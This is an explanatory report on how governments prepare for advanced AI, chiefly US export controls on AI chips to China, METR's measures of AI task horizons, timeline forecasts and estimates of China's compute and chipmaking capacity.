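# How governments prepare for advanced AI: chip export controls, public institutions, and the case for acting early

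## What are governments preparing for, and what counts as preparation?

Preparation for advanced AI means the laws, public bodies, staff and plans that governments put in place before AI systems can change economies and security on a large scale. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and the United States and the United Kingdom have both set up public bodies that test AI models. Officials chose these measures while researchers disagreed about how soon such systems would arrive, and researchers now disagree more strongly.

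Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. One that only did scientific research might transform an economy without being general, while a general system might cost too much to run to change anything for years. Definitions of AGI also vary, which matters a lot when people predict when it will arrive. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counts as one this year may not next year.

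### Why governments reach for compute

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. They also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone with a copy of the data or algorithms can send it across a border in minutes. Skilled people are hard to count usefully, and democracies do not readily stop them from moving. Compute comes from chips, which are physical goods. A few companies design the most advanced chips, very few factories can make them, and much of the equipment in those factories comes from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. A government with influence over a handful of firms can therefore decide who can buy the chips.

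The compute used in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A developer with half as many chips needs 180 days for the same run, so restricting chips is more likely to delay a rival than to stop it.

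This matters to officials only if more compute makes better models. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, became convinced that it does between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he recalled that he and a small group of colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 getting the chip controls through the government. They finished shortly before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He said he could not have proved his view to anyone in 2021, but he thinks events have since confirmed it.

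### How soon might rapid change come?

One of the most widely cited measures of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025): it is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time and p the chance that the agent succeeds, the curve has the form

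p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

where a and b are the numbers that fit the agent's results best. The horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half, which is where log t = a/b. It measures how hard a task is. It does not measure how long an AI system can work alone, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

The 2025 paper found that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and it measured a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. By early 2026 METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but that estimate is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and explained that METR, where she works, has few very long tasks and often only guesses at how long they take people. Since May 2026 METR has warned that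 values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

Equal steps on METR's chart also need not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. A model's progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

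METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work because each is self-contained and a computer can score the result. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported results on messier work: its agents had a 46% success rate on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on this kind of work, well short of METR's figure for a model released in February. The comparison is loose, since the tasks and the models differ, but it supports Naam's argument against extrapolating from METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the gap between the forecasts and real work is widening. However, OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, so its data suggest that ability on this kind of work is lower than METR's chart implies but still improving.

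*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's own attempt to test models on more than tidy tasks. The researchers asked models to do work that calls for judgment, including designing new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article.

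The evidence that has shifted forecasters' views most this autumn comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. On 5 November they reported that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and its very uncertain guess that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot verify these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

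METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Counting a developer's chips will therefore not show how quickly its models are improving. Chips still matter, however, because the AI agents that now help researchers run on them too. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of these agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices.

Forecasts made from this evidence differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members have changed their dates repeatedly, gives some of the earliest dates. In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded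 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it.

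They name the METR report as their biggest single reason, so its uncertainty carries over to their forecast. Less than three months earlier, even on its most aggressive settings, their model had given a chance of under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one they infer from the report. Progress may have been faster than a careful forecast predicted, or the model may never have been much of a guide. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of their forecast but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below half.

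OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target shows what a leading developer is trying to build and by when, but it is not a prediction.

Forecasts differ partly because they predict different events and partly because forecasters disagree. AI that could automate AI research would not necessarily be able to do every office job. Lifland and colleagues give a lower chance, 35 to 65%, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mother Jones reports that many premises of the most alarmed forecasters remain hotly contested, and that even in their own circle most people expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than months.

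### The Klein–Buchanan exchange

In an interview published by the New York Times on 4 March 2025, columnist Ezra Klein pressed Buchanan on what the Biden administration had done about advanced AI. The Ezra Klein Show introduced the episode with the claim that AI able to beat humans at almost any cognitive task was only a couple of years away. Buchanan described the administration's work as a foundation for the next team, which would have to address AI that arrived after the administration had left office.

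Klein thought the response to advanced AI was too small if the most transformative technology in human history was two or three years away. He asked why people became vague as soon as they discussed what to do. By his account, the administration had done very little to hold the technology back. Its approach was voluntary, and it had asked companies only for safety data. Apart from chip controls, nobody seemed able to name a measure that matched the stakes, and he wondered whether policymakers were not thinking creatively enough.

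Buchanan's defence was that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He saw no contradiction in reading a trend correctly and having no "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for chip controls, which he considered a "robustly good thing" that the administration could do early to gain time. The administration had also built institutions such as the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, so that its successors could use them when deciding how far to regulate.

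Buchanan's case for acting early on chips does not depend on AGI. He told ChinaTalk that the administration had justified the controls by what advanced chips can do for nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that this was reason enough even if AI stalled. Such a step is often called a no-regret measure because it helps in many possible futures and does little harm in the rest. But he also said that a lead in compute only "buys us time", and that a country which fails to use the time gets "zero points". This makes Klein's objection stronger than Buchanan allowed in his March answer. If the controls are useful only when the government makes good use of the delay, then having no plan for 2027 weakens the controls too.

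Others objected to the premise. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came but thought Klein far too certain that it was close. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect what AI is already doing to people. It also describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's chief enabler. That description has some merit, since the binding measure Buchanan was proudest of applied to China, while American developers, as Klein had pointed out, faced mostly requests. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, asked what taking AGI seriously would mean for a policymaker, a question Klein had left open.

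### Five kinds of measure

Governments can prepare for advanced AI in five ways. They can deny or delay a rival's access to what advanced AI requires, as the United States does by requiring a licence to export certain chips. They can also find out what models can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute exist for this purpose. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025.

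A government can prepare for an emergency, for instance by settling who may order a data centre to shut down a model, under what law, and whom that person should call. It can also build its own expertise. Buchanan estimates that the Biden administration hired more than a thousand people across many agencies in 2023 and 2024 to work on AI. And it can cushion economic disruption, for example with wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job.

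These kinds of preparation depend on one another. Buchanan thought the best argument against the chip controls was that the government lacked the capacity to enforce them, though he says he never heard opponents make it. He rejected the argument but agreed that the bureau responsible was chronically underfunded. An emergency power is likewise of little use to officials who cannot tell what a model is doing.

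Measures also differ in lead time (the delay between a decision and its effect), reversibility and cost, and most arguments about when to act are about these differences. The chip controls took from 2021 to October 2022 to prepare, with senior support in the White House, and they affect only later sales. A wage insurance scheme needs legislation, a budget and a way to pay people. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a government that has not started on such a scheme is probably too late to have one ready for the first shock. It has time to run trials and correct its mistakes if AI on that scale is decades away.

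A change in one direction is seldom as easy to reverse as a change in the other. Officials can relax an export rule quickly, but they cannot recall chips that companies have already shipped or undo the investment a rival has made in its own chip industry because of the rule. Agencies can lose staff faster than they can replace them. By late 2025, Buchanan believed some of the people in US intelligence who best understood AI had already gone, and replacing them would take years.

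Costs differ in size and in who pays them. Export controls reduce chip companies' sales, which is one reason Buchanan thought it fair that the proposal had to survive a long internal fight. A testing body needs money for salaries and computing, a small sum for a national government. Income support could cost a great deal, but the government would spend most of that money only if the disruption happened. A government can sometimes postpone a cost in the same way by making an if-then commitment, a decision in advance to take a stated action if a stated capability or event appears. Mowshowitz proposes a test that applies to all of these measures. A plan is bad if it needs more time than would be left if advanced AI arrived in 2027, or if it has no fallback should nothing decisive happen that year.

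## How do the US controls on AI chips work?

A company must get a licence from the US government before sending certain chips to certain countries or buyers, and the government can refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has rewritten the rules several times since October 2022, often because companies had found a lawful way around the previous version.

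### How a sale comes to need a licence

BIS takes most of its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The agency's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and changes of user or use within a foreign country. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the technology behind it, the destination and the buyer.

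BIS publishes a list of controlled items and gives each kind a classification number. Number 3A090 covers advanced chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them, so a seller can't avoid the controls by building the chips into a server first.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security regulates them through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the Export Administration Regulations can apply to a product with no American parts if its maker used a US design, US design software or US-designed equipment. Nearly every advanced chip meets this test.

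BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Groups D:1 and D:4 list countries for national-security and missile-technology reasons, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. For the D:5 countries and Macau (the "restricted countries" below), the chip controls cover companies as well as destinations. A seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them, wherever the chips are going.

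In 2024, for example, a Taiwanese server maker needed a US licence to sell Nvidia's H100 chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, because the H100 is a direct product of US technology and the buyer's parent was in China. It needed the licence even though neither party was American and Malaysia was not then on the licence list.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters usually need a licence to send them even ordinary goods. A listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary, so in September 2025 BIS extended the list to cover firms at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended this rule six weeks later, during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension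 to 10 January 2027.

Officials review each licence application under a policy that BIS has announced in advance. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant has an unusually good case. Under a presumption of approval, they approve unless there is an unusually good reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they start with neither presumption. BIS can therefore let more chips into China by changing the review policy, without changing which chips need a licence, as it did in January 2026.

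### How the rules measure a chip

The chip rules set limits on performance and do not name products. Their main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip many of its calculations because they involve zeros. The rules use the speed without this shortcut.

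A quota in a later rule confirms the arithmetic. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the quota of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

Before October 2022, US officials relied largely on the Entity List, so a Chinese company not on it could buy the best chips available. The rule BIS released on 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. It also restricted chipmaking tools and chips for supercomputers, and it limited the help Americans anywhere could give to advanced Chinese chip factories, even where no US product was involved. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) calls the rule a "sea change" in export policy.

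The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included the second limit because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and a rate of 600, met both limits. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same TPP but a rate of 400, and later with the H800, a version of the H100 with its rate also reduced below the limit. Chinese companies could buy both new chips without a licence.

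In October 2023 BIS removed the data-exchange limit, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to put a chip under control. It also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only the area that a factory makes with an advanced process counts. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. A quarter of an H100, for instance, would have a TPP of about 3,950, well under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. The limits for data-centre chips became:

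- **Full control:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Grey zone:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Sellers of grey-zone chips had to notify BIS before shipping them to China, and BIS could then demand a licence.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside both categories. The chip reportedly has the same area as the H100 but performs only about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the grey zone begins for a chip of its density. Its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put it in the grey zone even at that TPP.

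| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

The H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed, which often determines how quickly a trained model can produce text because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters repeatedly. The H20 was therefore a poor substitute for the H100 in training models but a fairly good one in running them.

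BIS had also seen Chinese companies use third countries to obtain restricted chips, so it extended the licence requirement to most of groups D:1 and D:4 and introduced the headquarters test. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), this brought the number of countries covered to 43. Licence applications for China faced a presumption of denial, while those for countries such as Saudi Arabia had a presumption of approval unless the buyer belonged to a company from a restricted country.

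### Chipmaking tools and memory

Limits on chip sales are less effective if China can make equivalent chips itself. The United States could not prevent that alone, because the most important chipmaking tools come from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. That September, the Netherlands began to require them for the more advanced of ASML's immersion machines, the previous generation, and it added older immersion models a year later. Neither country's rules name China as the target. BIS expanded its own tool controls in October 2023, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch ones.

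In December 2024 BIS tightened the tool controls again and added 140 entries to the Entity List. Most were Chinese, but Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* notes that some were Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made tools that contain any US-origin chip, and told exporters to presume that every tool contains one. Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, were exempt from the new rule on shipments to China, but South Korea was not.

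In the same package, BIS also controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor in an AI chip, under the number 3A090.c. Earlier controls had covered processors, but Chinese chip designers could still buy this memory from the few foreign companies that make it. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the purpose as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

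Contract manufacturing left another gap, because a Chinese designer could order advanced chips from a foreign factory through a company that hid the real customer. In January 2025 BIS told factories and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip. They could overcome this presumption in several ways, such as by showing that the designer was on BIS's list of approved companies.

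### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, with exceptions for countries and companies that the administration trusted. The earlier licence requirement covered only about 40 countries, so a company could build a very large data centre in any other country, and Chinese customers might then use it.

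Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) sets out the tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, could have received chips without individual licences. China and the other embargoed countries would have stayed under a presumption of denial. Most other countries would have had a presumption of approval up to the quota of 790 million TPP that Perkins Coie describes. A government could have doubled that quota by giving the United States certain assurances. A single buyer could also have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

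The rule was also the first to control model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. This was a large step beyond controlling chips, since weights are only data. The rule covered only the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

The US government never enforced any of this. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, and after companies and allied governments had protested, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS removed most of it in November 2026, including the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

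### Looser rules for the H20 and H200

The Trump administration first tightened the controls on sales to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company simply by informing it. But in July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Export controls exist to protect national security, and it was very unusual for the government to take a share of the revenue from sales it allowed.

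In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. This was a bigger concession, because the H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20 and faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the new policy into the regulations in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, but its next-generation B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

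The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires exporters to show that sales to China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. The Chinese recipient must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Because the chips must enter the United States for testing, the government can collect its share through the 25% tariff that President Trump imposed on certain advanced chips in the same week. The rule also caps a seller's shipments of a chip to China at half of what it ships to American customers. Shipments of the same chips to China from a third country remained under the presumption of denial.

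The limit of 4,800 TPP remains, so the H200 still needs a licence. But officials may now approve a licence for a chip with more than three times that performance.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Under the October 2023 rule, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent computing time on one. The rule covered chips "for an entity" from China, but it did not expressly cover a Malaysian company that bought chips for its own data centre and sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, and that operators built data centres there to serve China. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled on to China.

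BIS addressed this remote access in an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the government has considered public comments. BIS dated its announcement 15 November 2026, and the text was open for public inspection from 16 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Unusually, BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

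Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The requirement applies above 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. TechCrunch gives a figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats.

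This threshold is low for AI training. The 90-day run in the previous section would need ten thousand chips, about thirteen times the threshold. The threshold is also less than half of what a single buyer could have received each year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule, so WilmerHale expects it to affect more companies.

The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share computing work as a unified whole. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without triggering the requirement. It would be difficult to spread one training run across those sites, but not to run a finished model on them. It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each company separately or to several combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a threshold for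 computing power that goes to a single company, while WilmerHale's account refers to companies in the plural. An operator with two Chinese customers renting 400 H100s each might trigger the requirement under one reading but not the other.

An operator that takes on Chinese customers after the chips have been imported still needs a licence itself, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original import. Data centres owned by American companies are not exempt.

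**Due diligence.** Chip sellers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. They must also look beyond direct customers, because the rules can cover a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese client. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. Some operators may not have this information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that their existing contracts may give them no right to ask who their customers' customers are.

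Sellers need no licence under the data-centre control if the restricted companies will use the chips only to run commercial recommender systems, but the exporter has to tell BIS. The systems must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. This covers a system that chooses which videos to show a user, but not one that writes product descriptions, because that generates new content. BIS reasons that recommender systems do not pose the same security threat, and the exemption could help Chinese social media and shopping companies a good deal. But these companies could use the same chips to train a language model, so someone has to check what is running on them.

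Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to buyers who are not allowed to have them. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the total number of countries covered at about 45. Recipients that are American or have an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, but it needs one under the data-centre control if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

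BIS will review applications under the data-centre control case by case, but it has not explained what it will weigh. As a result, an application to supply a Malaysian data centre that rents B200s to a company in China may not face a presumption of denial, even though an application to sell B200s to the same company does under the January policy.

The rule also affects data centres that already had Chinese customers. BIS maintains that exporters have needed a licence since 2023 if a company from a restricted country remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It now says that anyone who broke this requirement should come forward. This will surprise many operators, given BIS's earlier advice on computing services, and Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past arrangements "contestable".

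BIS may not have the power to do all of this. Its authority covers exports of goods, software and technology, but a company that rents out computing time does not send its customer any chips. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS's argument is strongest for new shipments, because it can reasonably require exporters to say what a chip is for when they need a licence to ship it. The argument is weaker for a data centre that imported its chips lawfully years ago and has not changed how it uses them.

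Those data centres have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The rule does not specify what happens if an operator applies in time but has received no answer by then.

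## Have the chip controls slowed China's AI?

The case for the controls assumes that if Chinese companies can buy fewer advanced chips, they will have less compute and will therefore develop weaker models, or develop them later. It also assumes that China's armed forces and economy will then get less out of AI. Each step could fail even if the one before it holds. The controls have almost certainly reduced the compute Chinese companies can get. Chinese models trail American ones, but only by months, and there is little evidence about military and economic use.

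### How much compute does China have?

Analysts usually measure a country's compute in H100-equivalents, dividing the combined performance of its AI chips by that of one H100. Estimates for China differ mainly because analysts count different chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, has published two estimates. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents one that covers the chips companies own, and *Geopolitics of AI* summarises another that covers where chips ended up.

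Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them, as does a count by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the institute's count.

| Estimate | What it counts | Method | China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled or rented ones | Chip sales, company accounts, analysts' estimates | Just over 5% of the world total |
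| Epoch AI, since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones | Customs and production records | About 10% (United States: 72%) |
| ChinaTalk, to about the end of 2025 | All chips, including smuggled and rented ones | Sum of each source of supply | 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million) |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | All chips, including smuggled and rented ones | Sum of each source of supply | 4.6 million H100-equivalents |

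ChinaTalk's total is 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counted worldwide, with a range of 9% to 24%. The more reliable parts of the total are legal imports (about 460,000 H100-equivalents) and Chinese-made chips (about 904,000), which Aqib Zakaria, who made the estimate, took largely from company reports. For the rest, which are smuggled and rented chips, he had to guess at the inputs and run a simulation.

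His colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train their models and serve their users. This second ChinaTalk estimate also came to about 2.8 million. The two men did not compare figures until they had finished, but Corvino admits they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Official Chinese figures leave the question open. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total for June 2025 of 788 × 10^18 16-bit operations per second, or about 800,000 H100s, which is less than half of what ChinaTalk counted inside China about six months later. Older estimates that gave China about 15% of world compute need particular care because Epoch's dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10 to 20% of Chinese AI supercomputer performance. Federal Reserve staff (2026) therefore treat the Chinese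 data they take from Epoch as a lower bound.

The gap is large by all of these estimates. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than ChinaTalk's upper estimate for all of China.

### What can China make for itself?

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and the state-backed company SMIC makes most of them. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, which gives Huawei less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Even at the ends of Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure is 6%. According to Feith of the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress puts Huawei at 1 to 2% of American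 production.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. One reason is that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the machines that print the finest patterns. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. The Center for a New American Security estimates that 26% of SMIC's chips from this class of process are usable, against 90% at its Taiwanese rival TSMC, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

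Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Epoch built its estimate for 2026 by working out how many chips each of Huawei's sources of memory could support:

- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity
- 430,000 with foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory

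Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million chips, before the United States restricted its export in December 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The memory control has therefore taken almost two years to have its full effect, and it would have looked like a failure if judged by Huawei's output in 2025.

China's own memory makers cannot yet fill the gap. The largest, CXMT, has started to make HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In Epoch's very optimistic case for 2030, China makes 18 times as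 much of this memory as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, since it has plenty of electricity. Huawei does build larger systems than Nvidia, including one that links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But larger systems use up China's limited supply of chips faster. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows this shortage. Epoch measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power the chips could draw, then estimated their number from that. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the estimate as about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7% of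 the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

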